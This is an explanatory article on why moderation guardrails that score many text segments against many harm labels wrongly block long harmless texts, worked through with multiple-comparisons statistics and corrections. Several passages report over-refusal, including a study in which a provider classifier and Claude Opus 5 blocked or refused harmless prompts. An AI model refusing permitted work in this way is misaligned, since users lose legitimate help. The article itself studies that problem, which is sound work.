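# How false positives accumulate when moderation checks many text segments against many harm labels

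## How moderation systems turn many scores into one decision

Automated content moderation uses software to find text that breaks rules, such as those against threats, hate speech or instructions for self-harm. Platforms apply it to posts and comments. Companies that run large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, apply it to both what users type and what the models write, and engineers call the screening component a guardrail. Many guardrails cut a text into pieces, score each piece for several kinds of harm, and block the whole text if any one score is too high. Each score has some chance of being a false alarm, so a long harmless text screened for many harms is more likely to be wrongly blocked than the error rate of a single score suggests.

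### One chapter, 200 checks

Suppose a novelist pastes a chapter of a crime novel into a writing assistant and asks for comments on the pacing. The 5,000-word chapter includes a stabbing and a scene in a morgue, but nothing in it breaks the assistant's rules.

The guardrail first splits the chapter into segments, which are parts of the text that it scores separately. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026), a study of guardrails on long inputs, describes a simple way to do this, which is to cut the text into non-overlapping segments of 64, 128, 256 or 512 words and run the guardrail on each one. At 256 words per segment, the chapter has 20 segments, the last about half full. In other systems, a segment is a sentence, a turn of a conversation, or even a single token (a word or part of a word, the unit in which language models process text).

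The system then scores each segment separately on, say, ten harm labels. Each label is a category of prohibited content, and its score is usually between 0 and 1. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the guide to the company's free moderation service, lists thirteen labels. Its violence label covers "Content that depicts death, violence, or physical injury", a definition that also fits most crime novels.

The system then compares each score with a threshold, the cut-off above which a score counts as a flag. In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) give the basic rule for a single score: the guardrail releases a text y if its risk score S(y) is at most the threshold τ, and withholds it otherwise. A check is one comparison of one segment's score on one label with a threshold, so twenty segments and ten labels make 200 checks.

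Suppose the stabbing falls in segment 14, which scores 0.86 on violence against a threshold of 0.80, while the other 199 scores stay below their thresholds. The outcome depends on how the system combines its checks. Systems usually use the OR rule, which flags a document if any check flags. Under this rule, the guardrail flags the chapter when sᵢⱼ > τⱼ for at least one pair (i, j), where sᵢⱼ is the score of segment i on label j and τⱼ is that label's threshold. Segment 14's violence score meets this condition, so the assistant blocks the chapter regardless of the other 199 scores.

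These systems apply the OR rule at every level. Chen and Hu's team apply it across segments, so one unsafe segment makes the whole input unsafe. *PGuard* (2026), which describes a guardrail from Alibaba with 29 risk categories, applies it across labels, flagging a position in the text if any category exceeds its own threshold. In *FreoStream* (2026), a single token that the guardrail classes as unsafe ends the whole answer. Mozilla.ai's wrapper for OpenAI's service, documented in *OpenAI Moderation*, fails a text when OpenAI flags it or when the highest label score exceeds a threshold, which is equivalent to any score exceeding that threshold.

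### False positives and refusals

A false positive is a flag on text that is harmless under the policy the system enforces. The policy matters for the novel because segment 14 does depict a stabbing, so its violence score is in a sense correct. OpenAI's guide gives a similar real example, a still from a war film that scores 0.86 on violence, 0.38 on graphic violence, and below 0.003 on each of the other eleven labels. The service flags the image, but the flag is an error only if the application allows war films. OpenAI therefore tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic blocking decisions.

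The opposite error is letting harmful text through. Recall is the share of harmful texts that the guardrail flags, so a recall of 90% means one harmful text in ten gets past. Raising the threshold tends to reduce both false positives and recall, though either may stay the same.

Researchers also use the word "over-refusal" for two different things. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies it to the language model itself, which may refuse a harmless prompt because it resembles a harmful one. The paper's example is "How to kill a python process", a question about stopping a computer program. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) applies the word to a guardrail and measures it as the false positive rate on XSTest, a benchmark with harmless prompts that use the vocabulary of harmful ones. The paper's own guardrail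 has a rate of 4.00%. In the broad sense, over-refusal occurs when either the guardrail or the model blocks or declines a harmless request or text.

Guardrail blocks and model refusals need to be separated when studying how false positives accumulate, because only the guardrail's come from a countable set of checks. A model that declines to discuss the chapter has generated the refusal as its answer, without a list of scores and thresholds behind it. The two may look much alike to the novelist, but software can tell them apart. In Anthropic's developer interface, a block by the streaming classifier arrives with a special stop code, while a refusal by the model arrives as ordinary text.

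When guardrail blocks and model refusals are counted separately, the guardrail's share can be large. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of prompts that look harmful but are not. The provider's classifier blocked 17.4% of them and the model refused a further 6.2%, so the classifier, not the model, accounted for nearly three quarters of the combined 23.6% that a user would experience as over-refusal. Opus 5 was the only one of the six models with a substantial block rate, so this result describes one deployment. OpenAI also warns in its guide that a model's polite refusal may itself trigger the guardrail if it discusses the harmful subject.

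### Why systems split text and keep labels apart

There are decent reasons why moderation systems score each segment of a chapter separately against each harm label, even though scoring the whole chapter once, for harm in general, would create fewer chances for a false alarm.

Some classifiers can't take a whole chapter at once. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, which detects prompts that try to override a model's instructions, accepts at most 512 tokens, less than a tenth of the novelist's chapter. Meta recommends splitting anything longer.

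Streaming is another reason. Chatbots show their answers as they write them, and a verdict that comes after the last word can't undo what the user has already read. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) therefore describes a classifier that labels every token as the model generates it. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, object that single tokens carry too little meaning, which in their account makes token-level decisions unstable and false positives frequent. They hold each sentence back in a buffer and release it once the guardrail has passed the text so far. The choice changes the number of checks a great deal. For an answer of 600 tokens in 30 sentences, a guardrail runs 600 times, 30 times or once, depending on whether it stops at every token, at every sentence or only at the end. With ten labels at each stop, that is 6,000 checks, 300 or 10. (In SentGuard each run covers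 everything from the start of the answer up to the current sentence, so successive checks share most of their text.)

The third reason is that guardrails more often miss a short harmful passage when they process a long text in one pass. A 50-word passage makes up 1% of the chapter but about a fifth of a 256-word segment. Chen and colleagues propose splitting the text to raise that share.

Labels stay separate partly because classifiers are much better at detecting some harms than others. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports each label's area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes how well the scores rank harmful text above harmless text. A perfect score is 1, and the labels range from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. Because of these differences, a single threshold would be too strict for some labels and too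 lax for others. Separate labels also allow separate policies. A publisher of crime fiction can raise the threshold for violence without changing the one for sexual content involving minors. Labels also let people see why something was refused. Anthropic attaches a category such as "cyber" or "bio" to its classifier refusals, and warns that benign security or life-science work can trigger them.

### Two error rates

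Such a system's "false positive rate" can mean two things. The per-check false positive rate is the share of checks on harmless text that raise a flag. The document-level false positive rate is the share of harmless documents that the system flags at least once.

Take 1,000 harmless chapters like the novelist's, which make 200,000 checks, and suppose that 400 of those checks flag. The per-check rate is 0.2%. If the 400 flags fall in 400 different chapters, the guardrail blocks 40% of the chapters. If they pile up in ten especially violent chapters, 40 flags to each, it blocks 1%. The per-check rate is the same in both cases, so it cannot settle the document-level rate by itself; one also has to know how many checks there are and how the flags cluster. (For checks that err independently of one another there is an exact formula for the growth.)

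Published false positive rates are often already measured per document. Yu and colleagues report a "streaming false positive rate", which counts a safe answer as an error if the guardrail flags it at any point, so SentGuard's 7.41% is a rate per answer. The variants of *PGuard* intercept 2.32–2.80% of responses in benign text traffic, which is also a document-level figure. Anyone who treated such a figure as a per-check rate would greatly overestimate false positives on long texts. The opposite mistake, assuming that a rate measured on short single segments holds for chapters, is probably more tempting.

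### The multiple comparisons problem

Statisticians call this general problem the multiple comparisons problem. Each test has its own chance of a false positive, so the chance of at least one tends to rise with the number of tests. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in a set, or family, of tests. The term goes back to John Tukey, whose manuscript *The Problem of Multiple Comparisons* circulated in mimeographed copies from 1953. In *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Multiple Comparisons*, Benjamini and Braun (2002) credit the manuscript with largely shaping research in the field for the next 35 years.

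Tukey gives the example of a researcher who runs 250 independent tests at the 5% level. If there is nothing to find, an average of 12.5 tests will still look significant, so 18 significant results would be only weak evidence of a real effect. Similarly, a guardrail with a 5% false positive rate per check would put ten flags on the average harmless chapter, and one flag is enough to trigger the OR rule.

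Each check is a statistical test of the null hypothesis that a given segment is harmless on a given label, and a flag rejects that hypothesis. The joint null hypothesis is that the document is harmless, meaning all 200 individual null hypotheses are true. The document-level false positive rate is the family-wise error rate when the joint null hypothesis holds.

Weak control limits the family-wise error rate only when every null hypothesis is true, which here means that no segment is harmful under any label. Strong control limits it for any mixture of true and false null hypotheses. Weak control seems to be enough for a guardrail that can only block or release a whole document, because one harmful segment justifies the block even if other segments are flagged by mistake. It is not enough if the label decides the penalty, for example a warning for one label and a ban for another.

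The analogy is imperfect in two ways. First, a valid test at the 5% significance level rejects a true null hypothesis at most 5% of the time, but a threshold of 0.80 on a violence score doesn't imply any particular error rate. Someone has to measure how often harmless text scores above it, and that rate can change when the model does. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its service and tells developers that policies built on the scores may need recalibration. Second, the randomness comes from a different source. A classifier that gives the same text the same score every time will either always block this particular chapter or never block it. Its error rate therefore describes a population of harmless documents, and will be different for a different population, such as cookbooks.

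Tukey also distinguished the family-wise rate from the expected number of errors per family. The difference may well matter in moderation, although Benjamini and Braun quote him calling it "a far lesser point". Both versions of the 1,000 chapters above average 0.4 false flags per chapter, but 40% of chapters are blocked in one and 1% in the other. The family-wise rate is the rate to monitor, since a second flag on a blocked chapter does no further harm.

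### What the system acts on

Tukey insisted that sensible control of multiplicity depends on choosing the right family of statements. In moderation, the unit that the system acts on determines the family. If the assistant removes only the flagged segment, each family has the ten checks on that segment, and a false flag removes 256 of the novelist's words. If it blocks the whole chapter, the family has 200 checks. If the novelist submits the chapter in five successive drafts and any flag ends the conversation, the family has 1,000. If the first flag suspends the account, the family for a novel of 30 chapters, each submitted once, has 6,000.

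Few companies would apply a rule that harsh to accounts. According to Anthropic's *Our approach to user safety*, the company may temporarily apply more sensitive filters to users who repeatedly violate its policies. Requiring repeated violations departs from the OR rule. Anthropic also acknowledges on that page that its filters produce false positives. If these count as violations, someone who writes violent but permitted fiction could be placed under more sensitive filters that flag even more of it.

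A flag does not have to lead to a block. The *PGuard* design lets an application report a flagged passage, interrupt the answer or steer it elsewhere. It can also pass flagged content to a slower, more thorough guardrail for a second check. A false flag from the first stage then uses some computing time, and the document-level rate that matters to the novelist is the rate after the second stage. The size of the family of checks still matters because it determines how many harmless chapters the second stage has to process.

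## What probability theory predicts as checks are added

Under the OR rule, the assistant releases the novelist's chapter only if all 200 checks stay below their thresholds. The chance of this is easy to calculate if errors are independent, meaning that a false flag on one check doesn't change the chance of a false flag on another. Real errors are probably never quite independent, so the calculation is mainly a reference point.

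### Independent errors

Let p be the per-check false positive rate, m the number of segments and k the number of labels. One check on harmless text stays quiet with probability 1 − p. Two independent checks both stay quiet with probability (1 − p)², and all mk of them with probability (1 − p)^(mk). The document-level false positive rate F is the probability of the opposite event, at least one flag:

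F = 1 − (1 − p)^(mk)

At a false positive rate of 0.1% per check, checking twenty segments against ten labels gives an F of 1 − 0.999^200, or 18.1%. Nearly one harmless chapter in five is therefore blocked, although each check wrongly flags only one harmless segment in 1,000.

F depends on the number of segments and labels only through their product, so doubling the length of a text has the same effect as doubling the number of labels. F grows almost linearly at first, because it is close to mkp while mkp is small. It then grows more slowly as more of the extra flags land on documents that already have one. At p = 0.1%, F passes 50% at the 693rd check.

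The table gives F for the same per-check rate and segments of 256 words.

| Length of text | Segments | 1 label | 5 labels | 10 labels | 30 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 words | 1 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 1,024 words | 4 | 0.4% | 2.0% | 3.9% | 11.3% |
| 5,000 words | 20 | 2.0% | 9.5% | 18.1% | 45.1% |
| 25,600 words | 100 | 9.5% | 39.4% | 63.2% | 95.0% |
| 102,400 words | 400 | 33.0% | 86.5% | 98.2% | over 99.9% |

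The last row is roughly the length of a novel, and with ten labels hardly any harmless novel would pass without a false flag. Streaming looks even worse. For the 600-token answer with ten labels, the formula gives a 1.0% chance of at least one false flag if the guardrail runs once at the end, 25.9% if it runs after each of the 30 sentences, and 99.8% if it runs at every token. A guardrail that scores every token is therefore usable only if its per-check false positive rate is far below 0.1% or its false flags cluster in a few answers.

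People quote the formula as if it described real systems. *Implementing AI Guardrails*, a guide from Splunk, which sells monitoring software, warns that five chained guards with 90% accuracy each will block 41% of legitimate traffic. The calculation, 1 − 0.9⁵, treats 90% accuracy as a 10% false positive rate, although accuracy also counts missed harm, and it assumes that the guards err independently. If they all misjudged the same legitimate requests, they would block 10% of legitimate traffic.

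If checks have different false positive rates pᵢ, the probability of no flag is the product of the terms 1 − pᵢ. Suppose the violence label has a false positive rate of 1% and the other nine labels produce no false positives. The average is still 0.1% per check, and F = 1 − 0.99^20 = 18.2%, almost the same as before. The average is enough to estimate F here, but it doesn't show that fixing the violence label would remove every false positive.

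### Limits that hold without independence

However the errors are related, the document-level rate F is at least the largest per-check rate and at most the sum of all the per-check rates. The lower limit holds because one flagging check is enough to flag the document. The upper limit, known as Boole's inequality, holds because the sum counts a document twice if two of its checks flag, so it can exceed F but never be less than it. Solving the upper limit for the per-check rate p gives the Bonferroni correction, and solving the independence formula for p gives the Šidák correction. Both are standard ways of making each check stricter.

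For the novelist's chapter, F can be as low as 0.1% or as high as 20%, a 200-fold difference. It is 0.1% if the same one chapter in 1,000 fails all its checks, and 20% if no chapter ever gets more than one false flag. If the checks are independent, F is 18.1%, which is near the maximum. Of the 1,000 imaginary chapters with 400 false flags between them, 40% were blocked when every flag fell in a different chapter, whereas independence would have given 33%.

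Now suppose the ten labels always err together, so that a segment wrongly flagged for one label is wrongly flagged for all ten. Each segment then counts as a single check. If the segments are still independent, F falls from 18.1% to 1 − 0.999^20, or 2.0%. Real labels may tend to err together, since a passage about a body in a morgue could raise the scores for violence, graphic violence and self-harm at once, but how often they do so has to be measured.

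A simple identity shows where the difference goes. Dependence cannot change the average number of false flags, which is 200 × 0.1% = 0.2 per harmless chapter in every one of these cases. It changes only how many chapters share them:

F = mkp / c

c is the average number of false flags on a chapter that has at least one. If the checks are independent, c is 1.1, so nearly every false flag blocks a different chapter. If the ten labels always err together, c is 10.1, and most false flags fall on chapters that other flags would have blocked anyway.

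### The effective number of checks

It is often more convenient to express dependence as a number of checks. The effective number of checks is the number of independent checks that would produce the document-level rate actually observed:

n_eff = ln(1 − F) / ln(1 − p)

The formula comes from genetics. A genome-wide association study tests hundreds of thousands of positions in the genome for links to a disease, and neighbouring positions are correlated because people tend to inherit them together. In *Is the familywise error rate in genomics controlled*, Halle, Djurovic and colleagues (2016) credit this definition to a 2008 paper by Moskvina and Schmidt.

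If a moderation team runs its guardrail on a large set of harmless chapters and it flags 6% of them, then with p = 0.1% the effective number of checks is 0.0619 / 0.0010005, or about 62. The 200 checks block as many chapters as about 62 independent checks would. A document-level rate of 2.0% gives an effective number of 20. The upper limit of 20% gives 223, which is more than the actual number of checks, because at that limit no chapter receives more than one flag.

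Halle and colleagues show that the effective numbers of tests in independent blocks add up, provided every block uses the same per-test error rate. So if the segments were independent, 62 effective checks over 20 segments would mean about 3.1 effective labels per segment. A text of 100 segments would then have about 309 effective checks and a document-level false positive rate of 27%, compared with 63% if the labels were fully independent. The main weakness of this extrapolation is that it assumes the segments are independent.

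The effective number also depends on the threshold. Raising the thresholds lowers both p and F, but the ratio of the two logarithms may change. A team that measures a value of 62 at one setting therefore needs to measure it again at another.

### Neighbouring segments and overlapping windows

A 600-word morgue scene spans three or four 256-word segments. If the guardrail wrongly flags one, it may well wrongly flag the others, so false flags tend to cluster in neighbouring segments.

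Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods, market crashes and other rare large values, has a measure for this. It applies because the OR rule depends only on the document maximum. With one common threshold, a document escapes if its highest score is at or below that threshold. Buriticá, Meyer and colleagues (2021), in *Some variations on the extremal index*, describe how the maximum behaves in a long stationary sequence, meaning one whose statistical behaviour stays the same from beginning to end. If each of n scores exceeds a high threshold with probability p, the probability that none does is approximately

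(1 − p)^(nθ)

The exponent contains the extremal index θ, a number between 0 and 1, so the effective number of checks is about nθ. The average size of a cluster of high scores is 1/θ. If false flags on one label come in runs of four segments on average, a text of 100 segments has about the same chance of at least one false flag on that label as 25 independent segments.

Some systems split text into overlapping windows so that a harmful passage is less likely to be cut in half. If the windows are 240 words long and advance by 80 words at a time, the novelist's chapter has about 60 windows instead of about 20, and nearly every phrase appears in three of them. If one phrase is enough to trigger any window that contains it, false flags come in groups of three. Buriticá and colleagues illustrate this pattern with a sequence in which each value is the largest of three consecutive random numbers,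 which has an extremal index θ of 1/3. For one label at p = 0.1%, sixty independent windows would give a document-level rate of 5.8%. With θ = 1/3, the rate is 2.0%, about the same as without any overlap. The extra windows would raise the rate more if false flags depended on where a window begins and ends, since each new cut would then be another chance of error.

Ordinary correlation is a poor guide to θ, the extremal index. For example, each value in a sequence might be 0.9 times the previous value plus fresh random noise. If the noise follows a normal distribution, θ is 1 despite the strong correlation between neighbours, so high values occur singly at extreme enough thresholds. If the noise instead follows Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, which occasionally produces very large jumps, θ is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34, and high values occur in clusters of about three.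 These clusters form because a big jump takes several steps to fade, and the sequence stays above the threshold in the meantime. A violence score that jumps at a stabbing and falls over the next few paragraphs looks more like the second sequence, though this is only an analogy.

The value of 1 for normal noise is also a limit, and the value at real thresholds may be well below it. Halle and colleagues calculated the exact per-test level that keeps the family-wise error rate of 1,000 normally distributed tests at 5%. At a correlation of 0.5 between neighbours, their result works out to about 985 effective tests, close to the limit of 1,000, so moderate correlation hardly matters. At a correlation of 0.9, it works out to only about 588, even though the per-test level of 0.0087% is already much stricter than the 0.1% in the novelist's example.

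Scores can also shift over the course of a text. A crime novel moves from a dinner party to a stabbing to a trial, so its violence scores are not stationary. *Extremal clustering in non-stationary random sequences* (2019) discusses this problem and cites earlier work on the difficulty of defining the extremal index for such sequences in general. A team can still compute the usual estimate, the number of separate clusters divided by the total number of high scores. For example, fifty false flags in twenty clusters give 0.4. This figure describes the sampled documents, and I would not expect it to hold for much longer ones.

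### Repeated scoring of a growing answer

When a streaming guardrail rereads the whole answer after every sentence, its checks share most of their text. *NExT-Guard* (2026), a study of such guardrails, counts an answer as unsafe if the guardrail triggers at any time, which is the OR rule applied over time. The result therefore depends on the highest score so far, which cannot fall as the answer grows.

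Individual scores can fall after rising, as *TRACE* (2026) describes for Kelp, a guardrail that scores each token. Kelp's verdict on a finished answer uses the final token's score, while its streaming verdict uses the highest score so far. At a threshold of 0.80, a harmless answer whose score peaks at 0.85 and ends at 0.20 would be flagged during streaming but pass the check on the finished answer. If both checks use the same threshold, the streaming false positive rate cannot be lower than the rate for finished answers, because the streaming check also covers the final token's score.

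The gap may be large in practice. Yu and colleagues tested several guardrails on StreamSafe, their benchmark of answers that include written-out reasoning. Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen flagged 45.39% of the safe answers at some point, and LlamaGuard3-8B flagged 59.41%. On complete answers, the same two guardrails had F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of 95.3% and 91.8%. On a test set with equal numbers of safe and unsafe answers, an F1 score of 95.3% would imply a false positive rate of at most about 10%.

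Repeated checks probably explain only part of that gap, because incomplete answers are also harder to judge. Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream, which was trained on labels for individual tokens, flagged 12.59% of the same safe answers even though it checks them token by token.

That guardrail also waits for two unsafe tokens in a row before flagging. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) combines this rule with a higher threshold for single tokens, so a very short harmful answer can still trigger a flag. Independent errors are very favourable to this kind of rule, although they are close to the worst case for the OR rule. If token errors were independent at 0.1%, a 600-token answer would have a 45% chance of at least one false flag but only about a 0.06% chance of two in a row. If false flags came in runs of ten tokens, waiting for the second token would prevent almost none of them.

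### Documents that differ

So far we have assumed that every harmless document has the same false positive rate per check. A cookbook and a crime novel plainly have different rates, and the difference matters even if the checks within each document are independent.

Suppose that 90% of harmless documents deal with ordinary subjects and have a false positive rate of 0.01% per check, while the other 10% deal with sensitive subjects and have a rate of 0.91%. The mean is 0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 0.91%, which is still 0.1%. After 200 checks, the guardrail flags 2% of the ordinary documents and 84% of the sensitive ones. Overall it flags about 10%, a little over half of the 18.1% it would flag if every document had the mean rate.

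The overall rate is lower because the false flags are concentrated in the sensitive documents, which average 1.82 each. Because documents differ in sensitivity, the checks are not independent. If a check flags a harmless document drawn at random, the probability that the document is one of the sensitive tenth rises from 10% to 91%, and the probability that the next check also flags it rises from 0.1% to about 0.83%. This dependence is as strong between the first and last segments as between neighbouring ones.

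A correlation shared by all tests can reduce the effective number of tests more than a much stronger correlation between neighbours. Halle and colleagues calculated that 1,000 tests amount to about 484 effective tests when every pair has a correlation of 0.4, and to 588 when neighbours have a correlation of 0.9 and the correlation fades with distance.

Differences between documents also make extrapolation to longer texts unreliable. The mixed population has an effective number of about 107 for 200 checks. If that proportion held, documents five times as long would have a document-level rate of about 42%. The actual rate is 19%, because by that length nearly all the sensitive documents are blocked but only 9.5% of the ordinary ones are. A team that measured 10% on chapters and scaled it up this way would overestimate the average rate for long texts.

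People who write about sensitive subjects account for a tenth of the harmless documents but 82% of the false positives. A crime writer in this group who submits the 30 chapters of a novel one by one can expect the assistant to block about 25 of them, while a cookbook writer who does the same with 30 chapters would probably have at most one blocked. The average false positive rates, 0.1% per check and 10% overall, don't show this difference.

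### What the theory cannot supply

All these formulas need a measure of how the scores depend on one another, whether that is c, the effective number, the extremal index or the spread of rates between documents. This measure can't be derived from theory alone, because it depends on the classifier and the population of texts. With p fixed at 0.1%, the document-level rate for the novelist's 200 checks could be anywhere from 0.1% to 20%.

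Estimating the effective number from the correlations between scores can give a figure that is far too low, as geneticists have found. In *Estimation of significance thresholds for genomewide association scans*, Dudbridge and Gusnanto (2008) used 359,491 genetic markers from about 3,000 British people. They split the sample at random into pretend patients and pretend controls, tested every marker for a difference between the groups, and repeated this 10,000 times. Since the groups were random, every apparent finding was a false positive. The smallest p-values from these runs gave an effective number of 227,838. The correlations alone gave 33,279, about one-seventh of that, and a threshold based on this lower number would let through far too many false positives.

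Halle and colleagues found a similar spread on a smaller scale. For 1,000 markers on chromosome 22, numerical integration gave 702 effective tests, while five quicker methods gave between 397 and 994. Using the lowest estimate would have raised the family-wise error rate from the intended 5% to 8.3%.

There is also no typical ratio of effective tests to actual tests. In Dudbridge and Gusnanto's data, the effective number was 63% of the actual number. *Independent test assessment using the extreme value distribution theory* applies their method to another genetic dataset and finds 947,109 effective tests out of 6,538,591, or 14%. The paper attributes this reduction largely to the small number of founders from whom the people in the study descended. Since the ratio can differ this much between two sets of human genomes, a ratio measured with one guardrail on one collection of texts is unlikely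 to fit another.

Correlations are also harder to use in moderation because most scores on harmless text are low. A correlation over all segments mainly describes how low scores vary together, whereas false positives depend on the highest 0.1% of scores. The scores for violence and self-harm could be unrelated across a thousand cookbooks and still both rise sharply in a murder scene. Geneticists can shuffle patients and controls to create data with no real associations. Moderation teams have no equivalent, so they need documents that someone has judged harmless. The direct way to learn F is to run the whole guardrail on those documents and count how many it flags.

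### Precision when harm is rare

A rise in F has a disproportionate effect on what a flag means. Precision is the share of flagged documents that really are harmful. It depends on recall R, on the document-level false positive rate F, and on prevalence π, the share of all documents that are harmful:

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that monitor language models, uses the same formula to estimate precision at a realistic prevalence, because test sets usually contain far more harmful examples than real traffic does.

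Suppose one document in 1,000 is harmful and the guardrail has a recall of 95%. Among a million documents, it catches 950 of the 1,000 harmful ones. At a document-level false positive rate of 0.1%, it also flags 999 harmless documents, so its precision, the share of flagged documents that are harmful, is about 49%. At a rate of 18.1%, it flags about 181,000 harmless documents, and precision falls to about 0.5%, with 191 false alarms for every harmful document it catches.

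Recall may well rise with the number of checks, because each one gives the guardrail another chance to catch harm, but even 100% recall would raise precision only from 0.52% to 0.55%. Precision improves more when false positives cluster. It is 4.6% if the ten labels always err together and F is 2.0%, and 0.9% in the mixed population, where F is about 10%.

*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives similar figures for defences against deception. If a defence stops 90% of attacks and has a false positive rate of 1%, its precision is 47.6% when one interaction in 100 is an attack and 8.3% when one in 1,000 is. In the second case, cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% raises precision to 47.4%. The paper recommends reporting precision for a range of plausible prevalences, since operators rarely know the true one. It also suggests checking only at high-stakes decision points, where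 attacks make up a larger share of interactions. Under the OR rule, making fewer checks also gives a guardrail fewer chances to produce a false positive.

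## Stricter thresholds for each check, and the harm they miss

A moderation team that wants its guardrail to block at most 1% of harmless chapters can calculate the false positive rate for each check from that target. Let α be the target document-level rate and n the number of checks. The Bonferroni correction allows each check a rate of α/n. For the novelist's 200 checks and a 1% target, that is 0.005%, or one false flag on each label for every 20,000 harmless segments. The Šidák correction allows 1 − (1 − α)^(1/n), which is 0.005025%.

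Bonferroni follows from Boole's inequality, so it holds however the errors are related. Šidák is exact if the checks are independent, but Hemerik (2026) explains in *Multiple Testing* that it can allow too many false positives when errors are negatively correlated, meaning that a false flag on one check makes a false flag on another less likely. The excess is tiny here, since even if no two checks ever erred on the same chapter, the Šidák level would block 1.005% of harmless chapters instead of 1%. Still, the independence assumption is easy to overlook. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) offers a Šidák level for running two drift detectors side by side, but states that it has not established when that level is valid for them.

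A bigger practical problem is finding the threshold that gives a rate of 0.005%. The team needs the score that only one harmless segment in 20,000 exceeds, and a sample of 20,000 harmless segments contains just one such score on average. (Thresholds learned from document maxima avoid this, since they need only the top 1% of documents.)

The number n should include only checks that can cause a block. *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (Schultzberg, 2026) makes a similar point about product experiments at Spotify. Suppose a feature launches if at least one of two success metrics improves and none of ten other metrics prevents the launch. Only the two success metrics can cause a mistaken launch, so the divisor is 2, not 12. Similarly, if four of the guardrail's ten labels only write to a log, the chapter has 120 checks that can cause a block, and each can have a false positive rate of up to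 0.0083%.

### Unequal shares for different labels

Boole's inequality does not require the checks to have equal rates. The team can give label j a share wⱼ of the error budget, with the shares adding up to 1, and allow each of the m checks on that label a rate of wⱼα/m. The rates of all the checks still add up to α.

The largest share should probably go to the label where a miss does the most damage, such as sexual content involving minors. If that label gets half of the 1% budget, each of its 20 checks can have a false positive rate of 0.025%, five times the equal share. The other nine labels split the remaining half, so each of their checks gets about 0.0028%. The team has to fix the shares before it sees a text's scores, because a guardrail that shifted the budget to whichever label scored highest would no longer be guaranteed to stay within 1%.

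### How much detection falls

A stricter threshold also misses more harm. To see how much, suppose that harmless scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that a harmful segment's score on the relevant label follows a normal distribution with mean 4 and the same standard deviation. Real scores usually run from 0 to 1, so this models how well the classifier separates harmful from harmless text.

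With a single check and a 1% target, the threshold is 2.33, and the guardrail catches the harmful segment with probability Φ(4 − 2.33), or about 95%, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of N(0,1). With 200 checks, the Bonferroni correction raises the threshold to 3.89, and the probability of catching the segment falls to Φ(0.11), or about 54%.

| Text | Checks | Rate allowed per check | Threshold | Harmful segment caught |
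|---|---|---|---|---|
| One segment, one label | 1 | 1% | 2.33 | 95% |
| One segment, ten labels | 10 | 0.1% | 3.09 | 82% |
| Chapter of 20 segments, ten labels | 200 | 0.005% | 3.89 | 54% |
| Text of 100 segments, ten labels | 1,000 | 0.001% | 4.26 | 40% |
| Novel of 400 segments, ten labels | 4,000 | 0.00025% | 4.56 | 29% |

Using Šidák instead would raise the 54% by about 0.05 percentage points. Unequal shares have a larger effect. In the example above, the favoured label would catch 70% of its harmful segments, and the other nine would each catch 49%.

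The threshold rises slowly, approximately as √(2 ln n) for large n (Lin, 2025, *STATS 300C*, notes on a course taught by Emmanuel Candès). But the harmful score varies by only about one unit around its mean, so raising the threshold by 1.56 cuts detection from 95% to 54%.

A cleverer test cannot recover much of this loss if the harm is in one place. Lin's notes consider n independent normal scores, one of which has a raised mean, in an unknown position. As n grows, Bonferroni almost always finds the raised score if its mean is above √(2 ln n) by a fixed proportion, but no test does better than flagging texts at random if the mean is below √(2 ln n) by a fixed proportion. With 200 checks, the transition between these cases is gradual, so the limits are only a rough guide to the novelist's chapter.

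### Holm, Simes and Fisher

The next three methods use p-values. A check's p-value is the probability that a harmless segment would score at least as high on that label.

Holm's method improves on Bonferroni when the aim is to identify which null hypotheses are false. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with α/n, the next with α/(n − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Hemerik calls this a uniform improvement because Holm rejects everything that Bonferroni rejects and sometimes more.

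Under the OR rule, where one flag is enough to block a chapter, Holm's method blocks the same chapters as Bonferroni's. Both methods compare the smallest p-value with the same threshold. If that p-value is above the threshold, neither method flags anything. Otherwise, both flag that check, and the guardrail blocks the chapter regardless of the other 199 results. Holm can therefore change only which segments and labels the guardrail reports.

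In Schultzberg's simulations, Holm and Bonferroni also had identical chances of at least one detection at every effect size. On Spotify's real experiments, however, Holm approved 4.5 percentage points more launches than Bonferroni. A launch needed only one significant improvement, so under the stated rule this gap could arise only where the smallest p-value belonged to a change for the worse. A moderation guardrail has no equivalent case, because a high score always counts against the text.

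Simes' test can block chapters that Bonferroni would let through. It rejects the joint null hypothesis if, for any i, the i-th smallest p-value is at most iα/n. For the chapter, one p-value of 0.005% is enough, as with Bonferroni, but so are ten of 0.05% or twenty of 0.1%. In the normal model, ten scores of 3.3 would block a chapter even if no score reached 3.89, the Bonferroni threshold. This could help catch harassment that runs through a whole text without any one paragraph being extreme.

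Simes' test is exact for independent checks and valid under several kinds of positive dependence. Hemerik writes that it is quite hard to find dependence that makes the test invalid. *Exact Simes inequalities for two-sided Gaussian tests* (2026) extends the proof to some two-sided Gaussian tests with both positive and negative correlations, but guardrail checks are one-sided and their scores are rarely normal.

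Fisher's test combines the p-values from all the checks into one statistic, T = −2 Σ ln pᵢ. If the checks are independent and the text is harmless, T follows a chi-squared distribution with 2n degrees of freedom. For 200 checks, its mean is 400 and the 1% cut-off is about 469. A p-value of 0.005% contributes 19.8 to T, compared with 2 for an average check, so one alarming segment is far too little to raise T from its mean to the cut-off, although 200 slightly raised scores can do so.

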